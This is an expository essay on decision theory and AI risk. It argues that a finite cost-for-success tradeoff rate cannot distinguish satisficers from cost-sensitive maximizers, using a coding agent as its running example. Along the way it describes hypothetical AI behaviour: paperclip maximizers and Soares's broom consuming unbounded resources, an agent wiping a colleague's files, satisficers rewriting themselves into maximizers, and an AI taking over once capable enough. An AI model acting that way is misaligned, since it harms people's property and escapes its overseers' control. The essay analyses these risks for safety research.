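# Why a finite cost-for-success tradeoff rate cannot by itself separate satisficers from cost-sensitive maximizers

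## What a cost-for-success rate measures

A cost-for-success tradeoff rate is the most that an agent will give up for each percentage point added to its chance of completing a task. As in decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options, whether a person, a firm or a program. People who study the risks of advanced AI are interested in the rate because it seems to indicate how a system makes decisions. A system that will give up anything for a slightly better chance seems to be after the best result it can get, whatever the damage. A system that refuses seems to be content with a good enough result, though this second inference is much less secure than it looks.

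### The price of ten percentage points

A user asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software, to fix a bug. The agent has a patch that it estimates has an 80% chance of working, and it can deliver the patch now at no extra cost. It can also pay for more testing, which raises the chance of a working fix by catching some mistakes while there is still time to correct them.

Suppose we now offer the agent a batch of tests that would raise the chance of success from 80% to 90%, and we vary the price. It buys the tests at $10, $40 and $50, but at $51 and $60 it declines and hands over the patch as it is. It is therefore willing to pay $50 for the improvement, to within a dollar. The improvement is ten percentage points, so the tradeoff rate is about $5 per point.

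For that figure to mean anything, every offer must start from the same 80% and the same full account. Otherwise, the later answers partly reflect money the agent spent on the earlier ones. The probabilities must also be the agent's own. If the user promises 90% but the agent's estimate is 85%, then $50 buys only five points by that estimate, and the rate is really $10 per point. One refusal shows that there is a limit, provided the agent understood the offer and could afford it, but no number of acceptances can show that there is none, because an agent that pays $50 and then $5 million might still refuse to pay $50 million.

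The same procedure works for other improvements. Suppose it gives these results:

| Improvement | Points gained | Highest price accepted | Tradeoff rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | 10 | $50 | $5 per point |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | $45 | $5 per point |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | $4.50 | $5 per point |

The last row is the one that matters for AI risk. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine tenths of the remaining chance of failure, and the agent will pay less than the price of a sandwich for it. Ask $1,000 and it refuses. (The rate happens to be the same in every row. Nothing requires that, and another agent's rate might drop sharply past 90%, or climb when the repair is more important.)

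Dollars are the easiest cost to count, but costs can also include hours of delay or side effects, such as wiping a colleague's files to make room for the tests. Whether the agent treats the lost files as a cost depends on what it cares about.

### Maximizers and satisficers

The success probability p is the agent's own estimate of the chance that the task succeeds. The cost c covers anything the agent gives up or damages to raise p. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. The stakes V are the utility of success minus the utility of failure, and the cost weight k is the utility the agent loses per unit of cost.

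The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. If failure at no cost scores zero, and every dollar hurts as much as every other, the expected utility of an option is

pV − kc.

Let V be 500 and k be 1 per dollar. Handing over the patch now scores 0.8 × 500 = 400. Buying the tests at $30 scores 0.9 × 500 − 30 = 420, so an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility buys them. An agent that always chooses this way is a maximizer, and it is cost-sensitive if cost lowers its utility, as it does here. If k is zero, only p affects the choice, so the agent buys the tests at any price it can pay.

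John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this idea its modern basis in 1944 by proving that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as though it were maximizing expected utility. Ten years later, Leonard Savage drew on their work and that of others to derive the agent's probabilities from its preferences too (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024, *Simon's bounded rationality*). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns the pattern of an agent's choices, and an agent can fit that pattern without doing any calculation.

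The idea of a satisficer comes from the social scientist Herbert Simon. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) starts from the limits of real decision makers, who seldom know all their options and could not work out the consequences of each if they did. Simon replaced the search for the highest score with an aspiration level, the level at which a result counts as good enough. In his example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. If bids arrive one at a time, the seller takes the first that reaches this level, without working out whether a better one was on its way. The level can also change. In Giarlotta and Petralia's account of the model, the seller raises it after a string of bids that fall just short and lowers it after a run of low bids.

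A satisficer is an agent that accepts an option because it meets an aspiration level, not because it is the best one. A satisficing coding agent with an aspiration level of 75% hands over the patch immediately. With a level of 90%, it runs the tests first if it can, and then stops. Later writers have used the word both more broadly and more narrowly.

### The last fraction of a percent

The best-known example of an AI system without limits is a machine that makes paperclips. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it to argue that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, could have any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible, and that its intelligence would not lead it to reject that goal. If well-meaning programmers gave it this goal by mistake, it would turn first the earth and then growing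 portions of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change the goal.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that replacing this machine's unlimited goal with a limited one does not remove the danger. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter, gives the case of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain of the count than by stopping. Bostrom's reason is that the agent may never eliminate its doubts, since it could have miscounted, hallucinated the paperclips, or acquired false memories of making them. It can use any resources left in the world to reduce those doubts.

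Soares (2017) illustrates the worry in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* with an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares, who then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on giving advanced AI systems the goals their builders intend, asks his audience to imagine the broom as a program that looks for actions with a high expected score. The broom gets no extra points for more water once the cauldron is full. But if it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will keep using them to raise that probability. It fetches another pail because the cauldron might have a leak, or because "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

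Soares finds two faults in the program. Its score leaves out the other things Mickey cares about, and it makes the broom maximize the *expectation* of that score. He treats these as separate difficulties, but they work together on the question of cost. A broom that lost utility for each pail carried, or each inch of water on the workshop floor, would have a loss to weigh against the extra thousandth of certainty. The broom in the story has no such loss, so its k, in the notation above, is zero.

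That does not remove the worry, because a designer has to think of a cost before giving it a weight. An agent that weighs dollars sensibly may give no weight to somebody's drinking water. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general pattern that a system will often push variables left out of its objective to extreme values. The argument predicts unlimited spending only of whatever the objective ignores, but readers often take it to make the broader claim that a maximizer with a task to finish will spend *everything* on the last fraction of a percent.

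### The case that most goals are not worth that much

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the opposing view in a long list of possible gaps in the case for catastrophe. Two of its arguments are relevant to spending, and they are easy to confuse.

One of Grace's arguments is about how much effort and how many resources a takeover would require. She would like some good romance in her life, and controlling the universe would probably help if it took no effort, but it would take so much that the idea is absurd for this and nearly every other human goal. She says that whether taking over is the best route to a given end is a quantitative question. AI systems might find it easier than people do, but it would have to be so much easier that a ridiculous plan became the obvious one, and she sees no demonstration of that. She makes a similar point about short-term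 goals. A player who cares most about winning the current timed chess game should not use up the clock gathering resources to invest in better chess.

The other argument is about the kind of agent. Exact utility maximization is too hard to compute, so every physical system falls short of it, and Grace calls all such systems pseudo-agents. She imagines one that falls very far short, a machine built from a huge number of "if X, then Y" reflexes that tidies a house reliably but never searches for new ways to do it. Such a machine has no drive towards anything extreme, because it has no general drive to bring about its result. She expects buyers to want systems closer to this one if true maximizers cause expensive trouble, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. In 2022 she guessed that machine learning, at least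 at that time, produced something more like the reflex machine.

Only the second argument denies that AI systems are close to maximizers, because the first is compatible with a perfect maximizer. Grace's example of a near-maximizer is a very ingenious thermostat that upgrades the house and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees, and she describes it as seizing "well-priced opportunities". She ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doubts that anyone has grounds to think it overwhelmingly likely.

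Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that even if a slightly superhuman system does better by working within the existing order, a single system could take over at some level of capability. For the coding agent, this would be like the price of the tests falling. It then matters which kind of agent refused them. A cost-sensitive maximizer that turns down the tests at $51 buys them at $49, and a plan it rejects today because of its cost may be its best option once it is more capable. A satisficer whose current plan already meets its aspiration level has no need to look for another.

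### From a refusal to a diagnosis

Grace never calls AI systems satisficers, but a reader could easily draw that conclusion from her position. If the frightening agent is the one that spends without limit on certainty, then an agent that declines to spend more seems to be a different kind of agent. Someone who watches the coding agent hand over its patch at 99% certainty, with money left, may conclude that training has produced a system that settles for good enough.

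A similar problem arose in economics, but there the ambiguous evidence was used to argue for maximizing. Demand curves generally slope downwards, meaning that people buy less of a thing when its price rises, and defenders of the classical theory counted this as evidence that consumers maximize utility. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon replied that a wide range of other decision rules would give the same slope. He cited Gary Becker, an economist who was not hostile to the classical theory. When the price of bread goes up, a household on a fixed income can afford fewer of the baskets that contain a lot of bread, so even a household that chose its basket at random would on average buy less bread. The slope comes mostly from the change in what people can afford. Simon listed it among the phenomena that "fail to discriminate" between the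 theories.

A refusal to pay may also fail to show which decision rule an agent follows. A coding agent with only $50 would turn down tests that cost $51 under any decision rule. So would a program with a fixed instruction to reject all bills above $50, which is close to Grace's reflex machine and makes no comparisons. Even the paperclip maker, the standard example of an agent with no restraint, would not melt down a thousand finished paperclips to slightly raise its chance of making one more, because it would expect to end up with fewer.

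A coding agent that will not pay $1,000 to raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9% has a limit on what it will give up per percentage point. Inferring from this finite rate that the agent is a satisficer requires two assumptions that usually go unstated. The first is that a maximizer would have paid, and the second is that an agent that does not maximize must be settling for good enough. The first assumption is doubtful, because a maximizer that loses utility by spending also has a limit on what it will pay.

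## Why a maximizer that counts costs has a finite limit

### The limit in the formula

Suppose the coding agent is fixing a less important bug, with stakes V of 100 and a cost weight k of 1 per dollar. An option with success probability p and cost c then has an expected utility of 100p − c. The agent has a patch with a 98% chance of working, so submitting it without further spending gives an expected utility of 98. If tests that raise the chance to 99% cost $1.50, running them first gives 99 − 1.50 = 97.50, so the agent skips them. If they cost $0.60, running them gives 98.40, so the agent pays for them.

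In general, an improvement that raises p by Δp adds V × Δp to expected utility, and its extra cost Δc takes away k × Δc. The agent accepts if the gain is at least as large as the loss, which means that

Δc ≤ (V/k) × Δp.

The tradeoff rate is therefore V/k. Here that is $100 for raising the chance of success from 0% to 100%, or $1 per percentage point. At exactly $1 per point, the two options tie, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats tied options as equally good choices.

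The starting probability no longer appears in the inequality, so the agent refuses to pay $1.50 to move from 40% to 41% or from 98% to 99%. At 40%, paying would lower its expected value from 40 to 39.50. This refusal is hard to explain by saying the agent regards its current odds as good enough, since the patch will probably fail. Someone who saw only the refusal at 98% might accept that explanation.

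The same rate determines how much a maximizer would spend to make success certain. Raising the probability from p to 100% is worth (1 − p) × V/k, or $20 at 80%, $2 at 98% and ten cents at 99.9%. Soares's broom keeps fetching water at 99.9%, but a maximizer with these costs would stop there unless the next pail cost it less than ten cents.

A finite rate does not cap total spending, however. Suppose a successful repair is worth $100 to the agent, and each attempt costs $50 and has a 60% chance of working, regardless of earlier failures. An attempt has an expected benefit of $60, so the agent pays for it. If it fails, the $50 is gone whatever the agent does next, so a second attempt is worth buying for the same reason. About 6% of the time, the first three attempts fail and the agent pays for a fourth, having already spent $150 on a repair worth $100 to it.

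### The same limit without the formula

The formula assumes that every dollar hurts as much as the one before. A more general argument does without that assumption and uses only the conditions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set these out as four axioms about preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each:

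- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

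The limit comes from continuity. An agent might face three outcomes: free success, success for $5, and free failure. The agent dislikes spending, so it ranks free success first. It would rather pay $5 and succeed than fail for free, so success for $5 comes second. By continuity, there is some probability q at which a free gamble on success is exactly as good as certain success for $5. With the numbers above, certain success for $5 scores 95 and the gamble scores 100q, so q is 95%.

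An agent with a free 97% chance of success will keep it rather than pay $5 for certainty. Under these axioms, a higher chance of the better outcome is always an improvement, so the agent prefers a free 97% chance to a free 95% chance, which it values the same as paying $5 for certainty. If the free chance is only 90%, the agent will pay the $5, because 90% is worse than 95%.

*Projective Expected Utility* (2008) contains a different version of the axiom that leads to the limit even more directly. If an agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some mixture of A and C to B, and prefers B to some other mixture of A and C, where neither mixture gives A or C for certain. By the first half of this axiom, the agent prefers some free chance of success below 100% to certain success for $5, so it will not pay $5 to raise that chance to 100%.

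This argument shows that for any given cost, some improvement in the chance of success is too small to justify it. Even a single cent is too much if the agent is already more than 99.99% sure of success. (If success at some cost is worse than failure at no cost, the agent will refuse that cost even to go from no chance of success to certainty.) But someone who worries about drastic side effects usually wants the reverse, a guarantee that for any given improvement there is some cost the agent will refuse. That guarantee needs a further premise about how the harm from costs grows.

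### Agents with no limit

The simplest exception is an agent with k = 0, such as Soares's broom. Even though its possible gain is limited, such an agent values success at $5 exactly as much as free success, so it lacks the ranking that the argument starts from.

An agent can have a positive k even if it doesn't mind expense for its own sake. If the coding agent has ten bugs to fix and one testing budget, each dollar it spends on the first bug is a dollar it cannot use on the other nine. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* similarly explains that governments place a finite value on reducing the risk of death because they have limited funds and other uses for them. Soares's broom, by contrast, has spare resources and no other use for them.

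A second kind of agent counts costs only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues mention the common case in which the first priority is to achieve a goal and the second is to minimize the time it takes. Such an agent picks the quicker of two equally reliable plans, but it would spend a year to raise its chance of success by a millionth of a percentage point. Its preferences are lexicographic, meaning that it compares options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

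These preferences violate the continuity axiom. The agent prefers certain success for $5 to any free gamble with less than a 100% chance of success, but it prefers free certain success to both. So no chance of free success is exactly as good as certain success for $5. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms always acts as if it were maximizing a form of expected utility, in which the utility may be a list of numbers compared in dictionary order. In that broad sense, the agent that puts success first at any price is also a maximizer, although its preferences don't fit on a single scale.

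Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should have such preferences. Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* discusses the common intuition that some outcomes are too terrible to risk for a small gain. For example, a person with an excellent life might refuse to accept any chance of death for a marginally better life. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, has the same structure. One reply is that people constantly take such risks. Someone who has just crossed a street may go back for a £5 note dropped on the other side, despite a small chance of being hit by a car. Stefánsson answers that this does not make it irrational to refuse, and that the person who goes back may not even think of the danger.

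His own argument challenges the intuition more strongly. Suppose outcomes are ranked from worst to best in small steps, and that in place of any given outcome a person will accept some gamble between the ones just above and just below it. Suppose also that a higher chance of the good result can always make up for a slightly worse bad result. We can then keep replacing the bad result with the next one down, raising the chance of the good result each time to compensate, until the gamble risks the very worst outcome. The person still finds this gamble as good as the sure thing. One can avoid this conclusion by drawing a line below which outcomes count as catastrophes and denying that the compensation works across it. An agent that puts success above everything else draws that line between success and failure.

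Dictionary order can also produce restraint. Shakerinava and colleagues focus mainly on agents that put safety first, for which the slightest chance of a critically unsafe outcome makes an option worse than any safe one. If the coding agent regarded the loss of a colleague's files in this way, it would give up any amount of success probability to avoid risking them, so its rate, in files, would be zero. An agent that breaks continuity can therefore have a rate of zero, whereas a steady positive rate means that success and cost are on the same scale.

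The third exception is unlimited V, where each V is finite but there is no ceiling on how large V can be. An agent that values every paperclip equally has a finite limit for any particular batch, yet for any finite cost and any chance of success above zero, some batch is large enough to make the gamble worthwhile. If V were infinite, the formula would break down, because a 1% chance of success and a 99% chance would both have infinite expected utility. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, every outcome has a finite utility, which avoids this problem.

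Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories that recommend such gambles reckless, because following them means giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous. They show that the alternatives are unattractive too. A theory that is not reckless must either give up transitivity or be timid, which means it permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A designer who wants one limit that covers every task has to put a ceiling on V and accept some timidity.

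### Costs that stop adding up

The last exception is easy to miss because it breaks none of the four axioms. An agent may dislike costs but mind each extra dollar less than the one before. Suppose spending c dollars lowers its utility by 10c/(c + 10). Spending one dollar then lowers its utility by about 0.9, ten dollars by 5, and ninety dollars by 9, and no sum lowers it by as much as 10. The table compares this agent with the one from the start of this section, which loses 1 for every dollar. V is 100 for both, so each percentage point is worth 1.

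| Points gained | Highest price if each dollar costs 1 | Highest price if the loss never reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1.11 |
| 5 | $5 | $10 |
| 9 | $9 | $90 |
| 10 | $10 | no limit |
| 20 | $20 | no limit |

A gain of 20 points is worth 20 and the loss from paying is always below 10, so the second agent will pay even a billion dollars for that gain. But both agents refuse to pay $1.50 to move from 98% to 99%, so someone who tested them only with small improvements would think they were nearly the same.

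The claim that a maximizer will accept "only bounded costs" therefore requires that the disutility of the cost eventually exceed the value of the gain. That assumption seems safe enough for money, at least if the agent has other uses for it. It is less reliable for side effects, because their disutility may level off before it exceeds the value of the gain. If the agent has already wiped a colleague's files, wiping the backups may add to the loss, but after that the loss stops growing because no copies remain.

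Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, build the premise into a design for a powerful AI system that would leave the world mostly as it is. They give the system the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u measures progress on its task, R is a penalty for its impact on the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. This has the same form as pV − kc. To stop the system from accepting a huge penalty in exchange for a huge gain, they want u to have a maximum that is not too hard to approach, and R to have none.

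Their own proposals show how hard the second part is. In one, the designers choose millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers. R is the largest difference that switching the system on makes to the probability of any combination of values. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the penalty, μR, cannot exceed μ. If the task offers a gain larger than μ, the system will accept any impact to get it. The designers can prevent this by setting μ above the range of u, but they have to know that this is necessary.

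### What people pay for safety

People also pay for small changes in probability, including small reductions in their risk of death. Economists express what they pay as the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation uses this figure to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost, and its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* explains the calculation. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to reduce their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they spend $10 million and can expect one fewer death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The name causes confusion because the figure measures what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

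Most of the evidence comes from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than otherwise similar safe ones, and researchers estimate how much of the difference compensates for the danger. The US Department of Transportation found 15 studies that used a complete count of US workplace deaths. It set six aside, two of them because their estimates, about $22 million and $36 million in 2012 dollars, were implausibly high. The other nine averaged about $9.1 million. After adjustments for prices and real incomes, the figure is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the version of the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) that took effect in March 2026. That is $1,420 for each one-in-10,000 reduction in the risk of death.

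Nobody takes this finite figure as a sign that people are content with "safe enough". The standard definition, which *Fair innings* gives in a model of expected utility, is the rate at which a person would exchange wealth for a higher chance of survival. *Consumer Perception of Food Safety and Valuation of Statistical Life* derives it for a person who maximizes expected utility:

value of a statistical life = (utility if alive − utility if dead) / (expected utility of one more dollar).

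The fraction is V divided by k. k is an average because the model assumes that a dollar is worth more to a person who lives than to one who dies. Someone with a poor chance of survival therefore expects less benefit from keeping a dollar and will pay more for the same reduction in risk. This maximizer's rate falls as the chance of survival rises from 40% to 98%, and an observer could easily mistake that drop for growing contentment.

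The figure applies only to small risks. The department assumes that people would pay twice as much for twice the reduction in risk, but says this no longer holds once the payment is a substantial part of a person's income. For the same reason, *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* adjusts the value downwards for an epidemic that could change a person's risk of death by almost one in 100 in a single year. Each dollar usually matters more to people who have fewer left, so k rises as they spend. Unlike a cost that levels off, a rising k makes the limit tighter.

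Economists can observe a finite price for safety, the value of a statistical life, and explain it entirely by maximizing. This does not prove that people maximize expected utility. Workers may misjudge the dangers of their jobs, and then their wages do not reveal the rate at which they would trade money for safety as they see it. The department also notes that when researchers ask people directly what they would pay, the answers have not consistently risen in proportion to the risk.

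### What a finite rate rules out

The coding agent in the earlier example refuses to pay $1,000 to go from 99% to 99.9% success. If it understood the offer, believed it and could afford it, then it neither ignores money nor puts success strictly ahead of money, because either kind of agent would have paid. The refusal rules out those two frightening agents, but it does not rule out a cost-sensitive maximizer, which gives weight to both money and success.

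For a maximizer with the utility function pV − kc, the refusal also puts a ceiling on V/k. The improvement was 0.9 points, so the rate must be below about $1,111 per point. That ceiling is high enough that the same agent might still pay $50,000 to go from 40% to 90%, and an observer could rule that out only by seeing it refuse a lower price per point. The ceiling also applies only to dollars, so the agent's rate in other people's files could be anything.

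Even agents that put success first are excluded only if they do so strictly. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 algorithm that ranks objectives by priority but gives each some slack, an amount the agent may give up to do better on the next objective. Suppose a coding agent puts success first with a slack of one percentage point. It will pay everything it has to go from 90% to 99%, but it will not pay a cent to go from 98% to 99%, since staying at 98% saves money and is within its slack.

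## What makes an agent a satisficer, and why moderation is something else

A coding agent that puts success first but ignores differences of up to one percentage point won't use extra resources to raise its chance of success from 98% to 99%. In that choice, it acts just like an agent that considers 98% good enough. Whether either agent is a satisficer depends on the definition. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reviewed more than sixty years of research and found that the broadest use of the word covers any way of deciding that does not rely on optimization. They could not find that sense in Simon's early papers, where a satisficer searches for something that meets its aspiration level.

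Even the narrower sense does not specify what makes an option acceptable, or which acceptable option the agent takes if there are several.

### Which acceptable option the agent takes

Suppose the user will run 100 tests on the finished repair, and the repair is a success if at least 95 of them pass. The coding agent comes across four plans, in this order:

| Plan | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
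| Submit the patch as it is | 90% | $0 |
| Hire a reviewer | 96% | $40 |
| Debug for another hour | 95% | $10 |
| Rewrite the whole module | 99% | $60 |

With an aspiration level of a 95% chance of success, the simplest kind of satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds. It passes over the patch, hires the reviewer and never considers the last two plans. If it finds nothing acceptable, it may lower its aspiration level, as Simon's house seller does. Artinger and colleagues cite a study of an online used-car market in which nearly every dealer did this, starting with a high price and cutting it at fixed intervals, usually by a fixed amount, until the car sold.

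An option exactly at the satisficer's level is good enough. In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) describes a man who listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, so he bought it and stopped looking.

This satisficer's choice depends on the order in which it meets its options. A chess player who finds a move that forces checkmate generally plays it without checking whether another move would do the same. Simon acknowledged that he knew of no theory that predicts which move the player will examine first. A house seller is easier to predict, because the buyers determine the order of the bids.

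Another kind of satisficer takes the cheapest acceptable option. It rejects the patch because 90% is too low at any price, then picks the extra hour of debugging because, at $10, it is the cheapest plan left. It ignores the additional percentage point the reviewer would provide. The rule doesn't determine a choice if the cheapest acceptable plans tie on cost or if no plan reaches 95%. This agent is partly an optimizer, since it minimizes cost among the acceptable plans. Artinger and colleagues describe a related two-stage model by Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson, in which the agent satisfices first and then maximizes if more than one option remains.

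### What makes an option acceptable

An agent can also have several aspiration levels at once. Simon gives the example of someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige. He represents each option's payoffs as a list of numbers, and an option is acceptable only if every number reaches its own minimum. A surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in another.

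Suppose the coding agent requires at least a 95% chance of success and a cost of at most $50. The reviewer and the debugging both qualify, but the rewrite, with a 99% chance of success, costs too much. If the agent raises the required chance of success to 98%, nothing qualifies. Simon stated that his rules don't guarantee that an acceptable option exists or that there is only one, and that an agent that finds none may widen its search.

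This agent refuses to pay $60 whether the money would buy one percentage point or fifty, so it has a limit on total cost but no price per point. Simon considered the alternative. He wrote that if the payoff and the cost of finding options were measurable in the same units, one could rank every option by a weighted sum of the two, as the formula pV − kc does. He objected that real decision makers generally do not know these costs and have no such weights.

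A satisficer that cares only about success can have a threshold for either the probability of success or the outcome. With a probability threshold of 95%, the agent rejects a plan at 94.9%, accepts one at 95% and regards 99.9% as no better. With an outcome threshold of 95 passed tests out of 100, it regards all repairs that pass at least 95 as equally good and all others as equally bad.

An outcome threshold does not by itself determine whether the agent should accept a plan that has a 96% chance of reaching it. Under Simon's own rule, an option is acceptable only if *every* result it might have is satisfactory. The coding agent would therefore reject all four plans in the table, and even a plan with a 99.9% chance of passing at least 95 of the 100 tests. So an agent can be easily satisfied with a result and still be very demanding about the probability of getting it.

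### Maximizing the chance of a good enough result

An agent can also use an outcome threshold by choosing the option most likely to reach it. Artinger and colleagues trace this approach to a 1968 model by Borch, in which a decision maker tries to minimize the chance of bankruptcy. They include it among models of satisficing, but point out that it is equivalent to maximizing the expected value of a step utility function, which jumps at the threshold and is flat on either side.

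The equivalence takes one line to prove. Let x be the number of tests passed, and let the utility be 1 if x is at least 95 and 0 otherwise. Expected utility is then

1 × P(x ≥ 95) + 0 × P(x < 95) = P(x ≥ 95),

which is just the chance of success. If the agent chooses the plan with the highest chance, it is also maximizing expected utility. In the table it picks the rewrite.

A step-utility agent can look easily satisfied to an observer even when it is maximizing expected utility. Suppose one repair is certain to pass 96 tests, while another has a 90% chance of passing all 100 and a 10% chance of passing only 86. The second passes 98.6 tests on average, so an agent that values every test equally prefers it. The step-utility agent chooses the first because it gains nothing from the extra four tests and would get no utility from passing only 86.

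If success is worth V instead of 1 and costs also count, expected utility is again pV − kc, so the cost-sensitive maximizer already has a step utility for results. It values all "good enough" results equally, but it still chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

The freedom to take any acceptable option may itself be dangerous. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent whose aspiration level is an expected utility of nine paperclips. Once the agent is 90% sure that it has built ten, it has reached that level (0.9 × 10 = 9) and doesn't need to build more or keep recounting them.

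But suppose the agent can rewrite its own program. A maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected number of paperclips, so in the satisficer's place it would produce at least as many on average. Instead of carrying out its own plan for reaching nine, the satisficer could turn itself into a maximizer. This is easier if the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple. Armstrong concludes that unless the programming rules out every version of this trick, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, except where other agents would punish a satisficer for becoming a maximizer.

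In the comments on the post, one reader asked why a satisficer already above its aspiration level wouldn't be satisfied to stay as it is. The reply was that becoming a maximizer would meet the aspiration level, while remaining a satisficer might not. This supports a weaker claim than the one in the post's title. It shows that a satisficer has no reason to resist becoming a maximizer, but not that it would prefer to become one if some other plan is also good enough. Whether it becomes one then depends on which acceptable option it finds first, or on how it breaks ties.

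A commenter, BruceyB, described a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally the Satisficer, whose level is nine expected paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, since they meet her level, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her level. A maximizer would turn down the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets Sally's level, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

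Other readers replied that Sally wouldn't have to rewrite herself if she chose a whole strategy before the toss and stuck to it. Armstrong liked BruceyB's example and added to his post that a satisficer of this kind would behave like a maximizer in many situations. But the example depends on the numbers. If the losing prize were nine paperclips, Sally could expect nine without changing anything.

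Another commenter questioned where Armstrong had put the limit. Armstrong's agent calculates the average number of paperclips and ignores any excess over nine. Suppose it has one chance in 10^100 of getting 10^101 paperclips. The average is ten, so the gamble is acceptable, although it will almost certainly yield nothing. If the agent instead counted at most nine paperclips in each possible outcome before averaging, the gamble would be nearly worthless, and nine paperclips for certain would be far better. This second agent has a good reason not to become an ordinary paperclip maximizer, which would take the gamble. But it is already a maximizer, with a utility function that stops rising at nine. Armstrong debated a similar definition with another reader, and they eventually agreed that their disagreement was about words.

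One commenter claimed that the standard definition of a satisficer in AI is an agent that takes all its costs into account. A maximizer would then have a utility function like p, where p is the number of paperclips, and a satisficer would have one like p − c, where c is the cost. Someone replied that such satisficers are just maximizers whose utility functions include constraints. Under this definition, every cost-sensitive maximizer would be a satisficer, so a finite tradeoff rate could not tell them apart.

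Armstrong's argument works because his satisficer has no rule for choosing among acceptable plans. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) proposes a design that uses this freedom deliberately. The user gives the agent a set of acceptable totals, such as ten pieces of fruit in any mix of apples and oranges for at most €1 each. The agent plans its actions so that the expected totals fall within the set, and it never combines them into one score to maximize. Since many plans usually qualify, designers can add safety criteria that steer the agent towards more conservative ones.

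The guarantee holds in a finite world that the agent has a complete model of, and it applies to averages. An agent that bought either no fruit or twenty pieces, with equal probability, would meet the target of ten on average. The safety criteria, which Dima and colleagues describe as heuristic, have to exclude plans like that.

### How much an agent wants

None of these rules limits how high the aspiration level can be. Schmidtz therefore distinguishes satisficing, a way of choosing whose alternative is optimizing, from moderation, which concerns how much one wants. His example of an immoderate satisficer is a person whose goal in life is to be a millionaire by the age of thirty. An optimizer can also be moderate, because the goods that would satisfy her most may not amount to much.

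For an AI agent it also matters how much it will spend or damage to get what it wants, so moderation here includes accepting only limited costs. All four combinations are possible:

| | Satisficer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Takes the first plan it finds with at least a 90% chance of success and a cost of at most $50 | Picks the plan with the highest 100p − c, so it pays at most $1 per percentage point |
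| Immoderate | Takes the first plan it finds with at least a 99.9% chance of success, even if that uses up its owner's savings | Picks the plan with the highest chance of success, whatever the cost |

Suppose each of the four agents has a free plan with a 99% chance of success, and we offer to raise the chance to 99.9% for $1,000. The immoderate satisficer and the immoderate maximizer both pay if they can afford it and see no other way to reach 99.9%. The two moderate agents refuse. An agent's choice therefore shows whether it is moderate, but not whether it is a satisficer or a maximizer.

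The moderate maximizer's restraint depends on how much it values success relative to cost. If success were worth 200,000 to it instead of 100, the extra 0.9 percentage points would be worth 1,800, and the same decision rule would lead it to pay the $1,000. The moderate satisficer would still refuse unless its aspiration levels changed.

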